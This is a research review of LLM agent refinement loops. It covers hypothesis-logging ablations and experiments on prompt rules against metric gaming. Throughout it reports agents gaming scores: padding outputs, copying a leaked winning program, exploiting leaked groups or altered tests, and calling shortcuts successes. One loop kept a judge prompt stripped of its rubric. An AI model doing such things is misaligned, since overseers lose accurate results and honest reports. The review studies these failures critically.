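Travis Smith, an independent researcher, built the system to write programs that find DNA motifs. A transcription factor is a protein that turns genes on or off by attaching to DNA, usually where a short pattern, called its motif, appears. A motif-finding program reads sequences that the protein attached to and works out the motif. The main score is the probability that a real binding sequence matches the motif better than a decoy does, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

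The agent, running GLM-4.7, edited one such program. For every edit it had to write down a hypothesis, a numerical range for the expected score, the code change, the mechanism, a result that would prove the hypothesis wrong, and the earlier experiments it relied on. Afterwards it had to reconcile the prediction with the result in writing. It also kept a notebook of mechanisms it had tested. Smith had found that just telling the agent to follow the scientific method did not work, because it skipped the prediction or wrote the hypothesis after the fact. The final version therefore made the agent save its prediction to a file before it wrote any code.

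The system's program scored 0.842 across 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. Its lead was just as large on the 117 proteins not used in its development. In August 2026 Smith registered an experiment to find out which of the system's steps accounted for the program's performance.

Smith ran each of ten variants ten times, with 15 scored iterations per run, and excluded one run. All the variants started from the same program and used the same score, computed on 15 synthetic proteins. Smith also collected 114 one-shot attempts with the full set of steps in the prompt and 88 with none of the steps. The last two columns of the table compare each variant with a sampling baseline, the best of 15 attempts from each pool.

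| Variant | Average best score after 15 iterations | Compared with full-prompt draws | Compared with no-steps draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 | Above | Above |
| Full steps, no reconciliation | 0.854 | Borderline above | Above |
| No steps, but with record files | 0.850 | Level | Above |
| Full steps, no notebook | 0.849 | Level | Borderline above |
| No steps | 0.846 | Level | Level |
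| *Expected best of 15 one-shot attempts* | *0.846* | | |
| Full steps, no predictions | 0.843 | Level | Borderline below |
| Full steps, total score only | 0.832 | Below | Below |
| No steps, total score only | 0.811 | Below | Below |
| Full steps, enforced worksheet format | 0.807 | Below | Below |
| Full steps | 0.794 | Below | Below |

The minimal prompt contained only the problem, instructions for running the evaluation, the starting program and the agent's last attempt. It scored highest and used about 7 million tokens per run, compared with 111 million for the full set of steps. Fifteen one-shot attempts used about 15 million tokens.

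Smith counts seven of the ten variants as failing to beat sampling, based on a comparison with the no-steps pool. That pool's prompt doesn't match the six variants that kept most or all of the steps. The full prompt is a closer match, and against draws from it, none of the six was clearly ahead and three were clearly behind. The variant without reconciliation came closest to being clearly ahead, with a p-value of 0.052.

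The minimal prompt's lead seems to have come from iterating and not from a better prompt. It has no matching pool of one-shot attempts, but subtracting its average gain from its final score puts its starting point at about 0.774, close to the average one-shot attempt in the two other pools (0.764 and 0.780). Iterating also did better than repeated sampling, since the minimal prompt's average score of 0.890 was higher than the best of all 202 one-shot attempts (0.869).

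These comparisons also undermine the common use of rising scores as evidence that an agent is building up an understanding of the problem. Scores within a run rose over time, but Smith reproduced the same curves by taking unrelated one-shot attempts in sequence and keeping the best score so far.

### Predictions of the score

In the five variants that kept the prediction step, the actual score fell within the agent's predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the variant, and 49% of the time with the full set of steps. Most misses were below the range, so the agent was too optimistic, except in the variant with the enforced worksheet, where misses were split evenly above and below. The predictions did not improve over a run, even though the agent could read its earlier predictions and their results.

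The 32% came from the variant without reconciliation, and the other four were at 49% or higher. Reviewing its misses may therefore have helped the agent forecast, or taught it to give wider ranges, without helping it write better programs.

Forecasts of the score are also a weak test of a theory. A forecast about DNA, such as which proteins would gain from a wider motif, would have tested whether the hypothesis was right. The worksheet included a question about the expected mechanism, but the reported hit rates cover only the score forecasts.

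### Scores on real DNA

The 15 synthetic proteins were a proxy for performance on real sequences. After the runs, Smith scored 256 saved programs and 197 one-shot programs on real binding data for 53 proteins, with random stretches of the human genome as decoys. The differences between the variants nearly disappeared. The best program from the full set of steps scored 0.877, the best from the minimal prompt 0.874, and the best one-shot program 0.876.

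The methods are nearly equal here, but Smith found each of these programs by looking at the held-out scores. A user who had only the proxy would have chosen different ones. The best one-shot program had a proxy score of 0.802, well below the 0.846 expected from the best of 15, so a loop that selected on the proxy would probably have discarded it. The comparison shows that every method could produce a good program, but not that selecting on the proxy would have kept it. The highest held-out score in the study, 0.882, came from a separate evolutionary search whose prompt included some framing text. Two more runs with the same settings reached only 0.805 and 0.702.

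In one run without any of the steps, an early program scored 0.816 on the real data, one from the middle of the run scored 0.844, and a late one scored 0.699. Over the same run, the proxy score rose to 1.019, the highest of any loop variant. A probability cannot exceed 1, but the evaluation appears to add a bonus for speed. In the evolutionary searches, a program with a proxy score of 1.02 returned no motifs on real data.

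This failure also occurred without iteration. Smith drew different numbers of one-shot attempts from each pool, picked the one with the highest proxy score and looked up its held-out score. With the no-steps pool, drawing more attempts improved the result until it levelled off. With the full-prompt pool, drawing more made the result worse, because the attempt with the highest proxy score was a broken program. The chance of including that program is about 12% for 15 draws with replacement from a pool of 114, and about 59% for 100 draws. The theory of selection predicts this danger from a single broken candidate. However, because the result depends on one program, the experiment provides little evidence about how often such programs occur.

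### The exploits behind the scores

An ablation that compares proxy scores can't show whether a step prevents gaming, because successful gaming raises those scores. If the hypothesis step made an agent give up an exploit, the agent's score would drop and the step would look harmful in the table above.

An appendix gives some evidence that this happened. It counts uses of an exploit called return-stuffing, which presumably means padding the list of motifs that a program returns. The exploit appeared in 13 of 61 cases with the minimal prompt and in none of 38 in the variant without reconciliation. If the cases were independent and equally likely to involve the exploit, a split this uneven would happen about one time in a thousand. But the cases came from at most ten runs per variant, and an exploit that enters a program tends to stay there, so a few runs could account for all 13.

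Smith takes these counts as evidence that reconciliation changed the content of edits but not their results. This inference is hard to follow, because the variant with no exploits had no reconciliation step. If any step prevented exploits, it was one that this variant kept, such as the hypothesis, the prediction or the notebook. This variant also had a much longer prompt, which may have mattered more than any of these steps.

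A loop that improves less has fewer chances to exploit its score, so the steps might have reduced gaming only by slowing the search. That explanation doesn't fit the variant without reconciliation very well, because its runs typically peaked at about iteration 11 or 12, sooner than any other variant's, and its average score was the second highest. A better comparison would count exploits among programs with similar proxy scores.

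Two one-shot runs also cheated more directly. After a temporary leak, they read the study's leaderboard and submitted exact copies of an archived winning program. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period before analysing the pool. The two runs that copied had no hypothesis or prediction steps in their prompts, but they also had access that other runs lacked, so they can't show whether the steps would have made a difference.

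### What the ablation can support

With this model, on this task and within 15 iterations, the full set of steps cost about seven times as much as sampling and gave lower proxy scores. This evidence is too narrow to support Smith's conclusion that the ablations "prove that LLM-agents do not make use of an imposed process" to build up a model of a problem.

With ten runs per variant, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.063 between two variants. The gap between the minimal prompt and the full set of steps was 0.088, well above that threshold. Gaps attributed to single components were about 0.01 to 0.04, and Smith estimates that detecting them would take 27 to 45 runs per variant. Comparisons with the one-shot pools can detect gaps as small as 0.015 to 0.030.

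All four variants that removed one part of the full version scored higher than the full version did. The variant without the prediction step had an average top score 0.045 higher. A rough 95% interval for that difference, using the reported spread for the full version and a typical spread for the variant, runs from −0.02 to 0.11. Despite the low power, this makes it unlikely that predictions raised the proxy by much more than 0.02, though they could have been harmless or harmful.

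Smith had registered the opposite expectation, that a version with parts removed could not beat the full version. The registered comparisons fell far short of confirming this, and Smith stopped them for futility because further runs were unlikely to change the outcome. The finding that the reduced versions did better is therefore exploratory, as Smith acknowledges.

The experiment also changed how much context the agent had to reread, not only how it reasoned. In the full version, rereading a long context accounted for most of the tokens, and the agent's own output for only about 4%. The long context may have lowered the scores, in which case a worksheet of the same length with pointless questions would have lowered them too. The agent also made up its own hypotheses as it went along and had no outside theory that could forbid an edit, so the ablation tested a procedure for reasoning and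 not the influence of a theory.

Such a procedure might add nothing for two reasons. First, agents may write hypotheses but not use them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the reasoning records and revised a belief because a result refuted it in 26%. These patterns persisted even when the researchers gave agents nearly complete examples of successful reasoning.

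The other explanation is that capable models already do this reasoning without a worksheet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models update probabilities correctly as data arrive. Models without reasoning broke the rules of probability, but modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer when the problem determined one, and they stayed consistent over ten or more data points. Extra machinery for updating beliefs may therefore be unnecessary. Real research problems rarely specify the probabilities, however, so a model could pass this test and still ignore an inconvenient experimental result. The motif experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because removing the worksheet would do no harm under either one.

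### Successful edits with mistaken explanations

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, kept the hypothesis step and checked whether the hypotheses were right. In the paper's Metric-Reasoning Loop, an agent reads measurements, states what it thinks is limiting performance, chooses a change and sees the result. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5. Chacón Sartori recorded separately whether each change improved performance and whether the measurement named in the hypothesis moved as predicted.

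In one task, the agent tried to speed up ten small programs by giving instructions to the compiler, which translates code into a form the processor can run. Its changes succeeded 72% of the time, but only 41% of its hypotheses matched the measurements. For one program, the agent claimed that processing several numbers at once would reduce cache misses, which force the processor to fetch data from slower memory. The program got faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. The best speed-up was only 1.3%, so measurement noise may have contributed, even with 20 repetitions.

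In the other task, the agent adjusted the training settings of a small image classifier, and the pattern reversed. Its hypotheses matched the measurements 90% of the time, and its changes succeeded 60% of the time. If these figures come from a single series of ten iterations, as the protocol suggests, that is nine correct hypotheses and six successful changes. Once, the agent correctly blamed unstable training on a switch of training algorithm, then tried to fix the instability by limiting the size of each update. The validation loss, a measure of error where lower is better, rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

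Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much the agent could see. Processor counters reveal little about why a program is slow, so the agent relied on general rules from its own training, and when these worked it was often wrong about why. Training curves show directly what is going wrong, but not which remedy will work. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in difficulty, in the number of available changes (12 and 24) and in how much reliable advice exists for them. The check on hypotheses is also loose, because a measurement can move as predicted for some other reason, and Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in the percentages at 10 to 15 points.

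The compiler results show that a loop can keep a good edit along with a false explanation of why it works. If the agent then bases its next hypothesis on that explanation, the record of accepted edits will appear to support it.

Chacón Sartori goes further and argues that the agent's actions do not rest on its explanations. The experiment can't establish this because it didn't test whether changing or removing an explanation changes the action. An agent could act on a correct diagnosis and still choose a remedy that fails, as doctors often do.

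Two small follow-up tests suggest that more reasoning has mixed effects. In one, extended reasoning reduced mismatches between explanation and outcome from 50% to 20%, but the standard model still found the largest speed-ups. In the other, the success rate was 33% when the agent saw its last five iterations and 20% when it saw ten, with large differences between programs. Both rates are far below the 72% in the main experiment, so they are hard to compare with it.

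### A prediction about how the agents argue

A revision can also come with a prediction about something other than the score. *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues, 2026) did this with a system that graded 72 school essays from 1 to 6. Five agents took turns. One proposed a score, three gave evidence, reasoning and objections, and a judge decided. All five used Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model. The system initially matched the expert score on 20 essays, or 28%.

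Two people labelled the moves in every turn, such as justifying, agreeing or challenging, and Khatri and colleagues mapped which moves occurred together in each debate. In debates that reached the right score, agents tended to justify their claims from the grading rubric and then agree. In the other debates, they more often proposed scores, challenged them and responded without referring back to the rubric. The researchers concluded that the agents were not basing their arguments closely enough on the rubric. They rewrote the prompts to require the reasoning agent to name a criterion before applying it and to bar two of the agents from proposing new scores.

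This diagnosis led to two predictions, that more scores would be right and that the wrong debates would come to resemble the right ones. Both came true on the same 72 essays. The number of correct scores rose to 29 (40%). The distance between the average right and wrong debates on the researchers' map fell from 0.29 to about zero, and the number of turns with a justification rose from 52 to 225.

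The gain in accuracy is uncertain. Seventeen essays went from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong. Khatri and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.036, but an exact version of the test gives 0.054. They also diagnosed and tested on the same essays, so a fresh set would have been a better check. They did not compare the result with a different rewrite of the prompts or with a single agent, and any rewrite that made the instructions more specific might have helped as much.

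The change in the debates is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it first appears. The new prompts told the agents to cite the rubric, so more citing mainly shows that they followed the instruction. The 43 debates that still ended in a wrong score also looked the same as the 29 that didn't. If arguing from the rubric were the main cause of correct scores, far more scores should have become correct. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may simply have made every debate sound grounded in the rubric. A more demanding prediction would be that scores improved for the essays whose debates changed the most.

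Their design is still useful for refinement loops. The diagnosis included a claim about the debates as well as the scores, so the researchers could see that the debates had changed far more than the accuracy. A loop that recorded only the score would have logged a gain of 12.5 percentage points and treated the diagnosis as confirmed.

### Hypotheses that a computer can run

In the motif experiment, the hypothesis was a note attached to an edit, and the program could succeed even if the note was wrong. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the hypothesis is the artifact itself. The agent investigates a simulated world and keeps rival causal models of it, six in the standard version. Each model combines a causal graph with hidden factors and equations, so a computer can calculate its predictions.

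Each round, the agent looks for an experiment for which the rival models predict different results, and records each prediction before running it. It then compares the predictions with the result and writes rules describing each model's errors. It may use those rules to add or remove an arrow or a hidden factor, replace an equation, or adjust a number, and it prefers the smallest change that works. A gate rejects any revised model that contradicts earlier observations, even if it explains the latest one.

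Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. The explanation score measures how well the agent described the true law, which it never saw. The ablations below used GPT-5.5.

| Version | Explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, six rival models | 75.1% | 0.0003 |
| Free rewriting instead of specific edits | 70.7% | 0.0005 |
| One model instead of six | 63.3% | 0.0068 |
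| Ordinary agent, without the method | 51.6% | 0.0283 |
| Hypotheses in plain text | 48.2% | 0.0782 |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% | 0.1050 |

Written hypotheses alone did not help here either, since the plain-text version did slightly worse than the ordinary agent. The method worked when the agent could run its hypotheses and choose experiments that would tell them apart. The rules about how to revise a model mattered much less. None of these ablations removes only the recorded predictions, so they can't show whether committing to a prediction in advance matters.

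Repeated sampling doesn't explain the result. The ordinary agent solved 7% of the worlds on the first attempt and 27% with five attempts at each, while the full method solved 56% on the first attempt. All the methods had the same budget of experiments, although running six models probably takes more computation than running none.

Choosing good experiments may be the hardest step for models working without help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments, found that weaker models could update their beliefs and tell hypotheses apart, but struggled to use these abilities to design experiments that would separate the hypotheses or to make sharp predictions.

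The contrast with the motif experiment probably has several causes. Zhao and colleagues graded the explanation, while Smith's loop rewarded whatever raised the score. The agent also had less chance to rely on memory in Zhao's worlds, because it had to discover laws that differ from ordinary physics, but memory still played some part. In one world, the agent first proposed a force that weakens in proportion to distance, then added a screening term that makes it fade faster, and finally a correction at very short range. Both additions match ideas physicists published in 1935 and 1951, which the model had presumably read about.

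Zhao and colleagues also gave finished causal models to a weaker language model, Qwen3.6. Its explanation score rose from 31% to 74% when it received causal models from GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that those causal models contained usable knowledge, although any solver would do better after receiving someone else's solution.

All of these experiments used simulations with a known answer. Zhao and colleagues name noisy observations, costly experiments and the lack of a known answer as the next obstacles.

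### Criticism and new data from people

Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop with human participants in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*. Their system, Auto-Psych, develops theories of how people make simple judgements, such as which of two coin-flip sequences looks more random. A theorist agent describes a theory in words, then writes it as a program that predicts people's choices. A critic agent looks for patterns in the human data that the best current program fails to reproduce, and the theorist proposes new programs in response. The system then picks the questions on which the surviving programs disagree, recruits people online to answer them, and repeats the loop with the new data.

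The critic works much like a modification index and can capitalise on chance in the same way. It computes eight statistics each time and passes on those that are significant at the 5% level. If the program were exactly right and the statistics independent, at least one would still be significant 34% of the time. Auto-Psych is better protected against this than a traditional search because it keeps collecting new answers and scores programs on how well they predict data they were not fitted to.

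The protection seems to work reasonably well. In a study of how people interpret ambiguous descriptions, Prystawski and colleagues registered a follow-up with 1,108 new participants. Two of the three programs from the live runs predicted the new answers significantly better than the best starting program, which Auto-Psych had developed from published data. The third was not significantly better.

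The researchers also tested whether the agents could find a theory that isn't in any textbook. They simulated participants who followed strange rules, such as judging a sequence more random if it has more heads. Auto-Psych recovered these rules more accurately than it recovered theories from the literature, so it wasn't just recalling published ideas.

The winning programs were complicated. For coin flips, the best one had 17 parameters for the group and another six for each person, while none of the starting theories had more than seven in total. Prystawski and colleagues removed mechanisms one at a time to test which were necessary. Most of the complexity mattered, but removing the first five mechanisms from the winning program for ambiguous descriptions made almost no difference. One of the five dealt with whether a picture was in colour or monochrome. None of the pictures was monochrome,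 so the theorist had included a mechanism that the data could not support or contradict.

These ablations simplify the finished theories but leave the loop intact, so they can't show how much the critic or the written theory contributed. The choice of experiments also needs a separate test. Prystawski and colleagues cite simulations by Dubova and colleagues in which random experiments sometimes led closer to the truth than experiments chosen to separate theories, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. A sampling baseline for Auto-Psych would be fairly simple to run. Each coin-flip run could propose about 90 programs (six in each of five rounds, after each of three experiments), so the natural comparison is the best of 90 programs written independently, without criticism, and fitted to the same answers.

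## Experiments on rules and priorities written into the prompt

A designer can state in an agent's prompt what takes priority over the score, instead of prescribing how the agent should reason. For example, the prompt can say that a gain does not count if it depends on a shortcut. In experiments, such rules have usually reduced metric gaming, but the reduction ranges from almost none to almost complete. Most of the rules tested are prohibitions, and there is much less evidence on full rankings of criteria.

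### A validity rule for prediction tasks

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in a refinement loop. Each agent edits a program that predicts a target from a table of 50 numerical features, and a public test set provides the score. A held-out check shows whether the gains are real.

Every dataset contains a shortcut that raises the public score and is worthless on the held-out data. In one task, the rows come from groups, such as users or devices, and the same groups appear in the training data and the public test set. The target for a row in group e is

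y = β·x + bₑ + noise,

where x stands for the features, β for their weights and bₑ for a constant specific to the group. About 40% of the variation in y comes from the features and another 40% from bₑ. A program that looks up each group's past values can therefore predict up to 80% of the variation on the public test set. The held-out data has new groups, so only the 40% from the features is predictable there. In another task, the training data contains near copies of the test rows. The last task has coin flips as its target, so any lasting gain above 50% accuracy comes from fitting the public answers.

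One prompt asked only for the best score and banned using the test answers except through the scoring program. The other added a validity rule, under which an improvement did not count as a success if it seemed to depend on leaked data, duplicates, shared groups or any similar shortcut. The agent had to report any such change and could not keep it as its final approach. Each agent ran ten times per prompt on each of three tasks at each of three dataset sizes, for a total of 90 runs per prompt. Two language models judged whether each submitted program gamed the score.

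| Agent | Gamed, score-only prompt | Gamed, validity rule | Presented the shortcut as a success | Questioned its validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 31.1% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 41.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 54.5% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 1.1% |
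| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% | 42.7% | 16.6% |

The last two columns describe what the agents wrote in the 681 runs, under either prompt, that both judges classed as gaming.

The rule lowered the overall rate by 6.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 9.5. GPT-5.4 accounts for more than half of that reduction, and the other six agents averaged a reduction of about 3 points. DeepSeek's increase could easily be chance. Kimi's rates are low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments.

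Prasad and colleagues ran both prompts on the same datasets, so they could also compare the runs in pairs. Of 552 pairs with clear verdicts, 55 switched from gaming to honest work when the prompt included the rule, and 27 switched from honest work to gaming. About a third of the changes were for the worse, which suggests that much of the difference between paired runs was random.

The rule had a larger effect on what the agents disclosed. Among pairs that gamed the score under both prompts, the share of runs that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share that described the approach as invalid or questionable rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Some agents evidently obeyed the instruction to report a problem but not the instruction to drop the change. Their warnings would help people who read the reports, but nearly three-quarters of these runs with the rule still contained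 no such warning.

Under the score-only prompt, using the groups was not clearly wrong. A company predicting next month's spending by its existing customers would expect the program to use their past spending. The validity rule explicitly mentions shared groups and duplicates, which removes most of that ambiguity. An agent could still break the rule by accident, because a standard method that predicts from the most similar rows will exploit near copies whether or not the agent has noticed them. But the agents identified the shortcut or questioned their method in 59% of the gaming runs, so ignorance can't explain most of them.

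The rule also had to compete with the prompt's basic instructions, which described the lowest error as the goal and told the agent to keep a change whenever the score improved. Each round produced a new score but no measure of validity. Prasad and colleagues tried to correct this by having agents label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, explain the label in a line, and never keep an experiment they had marked invalid. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, 40 of the 71 with labels and 35 of the 63 without them gamed the score, about 56% in each group. One likely weakness is that the same model chose the shortcut and judged whether it was valid. In an earlier pilot with only three runs per condition, asking agents to log their experiments had seemed to stop cheating.

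### Prohibitions and pressure in puzzle games

The judges in that study were also language models, and they sometimes disagreed with people on difficult cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by planting shortcuts whose use software could detect. Five models played a word-guessing game, a disk-stacking puzzle and a sliding-tile puzzle. They could also browse files that included the answer and the game's faulty source code. The software recorded a shortcut if a model opened the answer or exploited the fault.

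The researchers varied two parts of the prompt:

- Rules. The model was told only to win, to win while following the rules, or to win while playing fair and avoiding any hacks or unintended behaviour.
- Pressure. The model was told only to win, to expect rewards for winning and punishment for losing, or to expect replacement by another model if it failed.

Each level had three wordings, and each model played each game ten times per level. Roth and colleagues varied rules and pressure separately, so their results can't show whether pressure weakens a prohibition.

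All five models used shortcuts less often with each stricter level of the rules. If the rules had no effect and ties were impossible, each model would show this order one time in six, and all five would show it about one time in 7,800. The rules therefore almost certainly helped, but even an explicit prohibition did not eliminate the shortcuts. Pressure made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used fewer shortcuts under higher pressure. The high-pressure prompts also threatened punishment for mistakes, which may have made the models more careful. Roth and colleagues call prompting "less effective than expected" in both cases, since people commonly assume that prohibitions prevent gaming and that threats encourage it.

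The strictest prompt banned unintended behaviour without mentioning the files, while another part of it invited the model to use them and said that doing so did not use up a turn. A model might reasonably conclude that it was allowed to look around. The software also counted opening the answer out of curiosity as a shortcut, as the researchers acknowledge. The remaining shortcuts are therefore probably a mixture of disobedience and misunderstanding.

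In a separate test, three models played ten word games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. Once a model had used a shortcut, it almost always used one again. This matters in refinement loops, where a rule has many chances to fail. Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a first breach from 10% to 2% a round, and the rounds are independent. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one breach falls from 88% to 33%, so a fivefold reduction per round becomes less than a threefold reduction overall. If the agent then repeats the shortcut, or the loop stores it in the artifact, one failure can affect every later round.

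### When a written rule has a large effect

Rules have worked much better in some programming tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification, so a program could pass only by violating the specification. On short programming problems, GPT-5 passed this way 92% of the time with a loose prompt, but 1% of the time with a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The strict prompt reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%.

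The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The model had to guess which request mattered more, and the strict prompt removed that ambiguity. Some apparent gaming is a reasonable response to an unclear request, which is the best argument for writing priorities down. The strict prompt also gave the model something else to do when it couldn't succeed honestly. On repairs to real software, a similar change of prompt lowered GPT-5's gaming rate only from 66% to 54%, but adding an option to hand the task to a person brought it down to 9%. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

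Specific prohibitions have also had mixed results. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) told models not to use the shortcut available in each of eight settings. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed before. It nearly disappeared in a task about recording sales, but changed little in the programming tasks. The researchers expect weaker effects in practice, because a designer seldom knows every shortcut in advance. Prasad and colleagues used more general wording, which is closer to what a designer could realistically write, and its effect was small.

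A rule can also stop an agent from gaming the score without getting it to solve the task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve properly or pass by tampering with the files. They used reinforcement learning, in which the score changes the model's weights, unlike in most refinement loops. Before this stage, the model had learned from examples, about 1.2% of which showed cheating. With no safeguard, it ended up cheating in over 96% of its answers.

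The researchers added one of two instructions during training. The milder one told the model to leave the tests alone and use legitimate arithmetic. The stricter one banned any trick to get round the checks and warned that attempts would invalidate the solution. Cheating stayed below 20% with either instruction, but the share of puzzles solved legitimately settled near 40% with the milder one and fell to zero with the stricter one. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The experiment covered one model on one artificial task, and it is unclear why the model solved nothing under the stricter wording. The result shows why an experiment on rules needs to measure task success as well as the rate of gaming, since an agent that achieves nothing can also have a low rate.

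Later instructions can cancel a rule. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B a written list of principles against gaming, which cut its gaming rate on impossible programming tasks from 27% to 2%. On 30 such tasks, they then added a sentence to the user's message saying that passing the tests was the only goal and that the model should disregard any rule that prevented this. The added sentence undid most of the improvement. The model was arguably right to treat the user's message as evidence of what the user wanted, but the result suggests that an ordinary demand for a higher score could weaken a rule elsewhere in the prompt.

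*Reward Hacking*, a less formal source covering more recent models, summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that an instruction against gaming lowered the model's gaming rate from 37.5% to 20.0% on impossible programming tasks, and from 13.3% to 3.8% on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. The older Claude Opus 4.6 improved less on the programming tasks, from 45.0% to 37.5%, and got worse on the screen tasks, from 24.0% to 31.6%. Newer models may therefore follow such rules better, although two models from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

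The security company Endor Labs found that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 programming tasks, even though the prompts included protections against cheating. Nearly all of these cases involved fixes the model had memorised in training. The company believes no instruction can prevent this, and a model may be unable to tell whether it has worked out a fix or remembered it. There is no comparable result without the protections, so it is unclear whether they helped.

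### Does the order itself matter?

Unlike a priority ordering, a prohibition does not settle conflicts between legitimate criteria. The validity rule in the prediction tasks works like a gate written in words, and the bans in the puzzle games are simpler still. One of the four prompts that Zhong and colleagues tested does rank writing a correct program above passing flawed tests. But it also asks the model to look for flawed tests, which could reduce gaming by itself, and none of the prompts reverses the ranking. The sentence that Meek and colleagues added comes closest to a reversal, but it cancels a rule instead of swapping the order of two criteria.

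No known experiment gives agents the same criteria, such as theory and fit, and randomises which one ranks higher. Research on conflicting instructions offers a partial substitute. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reproduces an example in which the system's operator asks for at least ten sentences, the user asks for fewer than five, and the model is supposed to follow the operator. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports that most models applied such priorities inconsistently. They did better with clear-cut requirements, such as which language to use, than with matters of degree, such as length. The study tested older models on simple formatting rules, but a conflict between theory and fit is usually a matter of degree too.

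The missing experiment could use the invented codebook on stopping a medicine, with its theory that separates patients who decide to stop from those who fail to keep going. Every agent would receive the same description of the theory and the score, followed by one of four endings:

- Theory first: if the two conflict, preserve the theory's distinction.
- Score first: if the two conflict, raise the score.
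- No order: both criteria matter.
- Prohibition: never combine the two groups of patients in one category.

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) provides a template for this design: it switches the main objective in the prompt between accuracy and pleasing the user while keeping the task information the same. The codebook experiment should also randomise which criterion the prompt describes first, because a model might give more weight to whatever it reads first or last. The agent should decide which edits to keep, so that its refusals are visible. Checks enforced by code are a separate remedy and would need their own comparison.

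As in the declined-gain test, the agent would receive two suggested mergers, here at random points in each run. One combines the two groups of patients, which the theory forbids, and the other is a control that the theory allows. Each raises the score by 0.08. The main outcome is whether the agent accepts the forbidden merger. A metric swap would repeat the experiment with a score that penalises that merger.

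| What guides the agent | Theory first, score rewards the merger | Score first, score rewards the merger | Either order, score penalises the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated order | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| The score alone | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| The theory alone | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The control distinguishes the outcome in the last row from a general reluctance to merge categories. The prohibition group would show whether a ranking achieves anything that a plain ban doesn't.

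The held-out check should cover the finished codebook. Coders who don't know which prompt produced it could use it to categorise new interviews with patients who later received a reminder. The researchers would then measure how well the categories predict who resumed the medicine. If theory-first codebooks preserved the distinction but predicted no better, the instruction would have changed the agent's behaviour without improving the codebooks.

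The paired results from Prasad and colleagues give a basis for the sample size. If each dataset has one run under each prompt, q is the share of pairs whose outcomes differ, and d is the difference between the two rates, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level is about

n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d².

The outcome changed in 82 of their 552 pairs (q = 0.149), with d = 0.051. Detecting an effect that small would take about 450 pairs. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 115 pairs with the same q, or about 235 if reversing the order changed the outcome in 30% of pairs.

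The metric swap also tests whether changing the score matters less when the prompt puts theory first than when it puts the score first. Detecting this gap takes about four times as many pairs as detecting a simple difference of the same size. But the gap should be large if agents follow the stated order, and 240 pairs would be enough to detect one of 20 points. A reasonable plan is 120 interview sets for each score, with one run per ending on each set, for a total of 960 runs. Repeating the runs on a handful of interview sets would be cheaper but would mostly show how agents handle those particular interviews. The 960 runs cover only one model, and the difference between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek under the validity rule is a good reason to test several.

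## Reports from production loops with enforced checks

Several companies now run refinement loops in which a program outside the agent enforces rules by rejecting any change that breaks them. Rules in a prompt, by contrast, work only if the agent follows them.

### A judge without a rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that revise prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. One of these loops produced the prompt that picked up its judge's preferred vocabulary.

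In an early version of another loop, a model acting as judge rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. A second model, the optimiser, rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. In one round the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder of a few bracketed words. With no criteria to grade against, the judge replied in prose that contained no ratings. The program reading the replies hit an error each time and silently entered a 3 for every quality. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's rating and the reference, improved from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore kept the broken prompt, and only a human audit found it.

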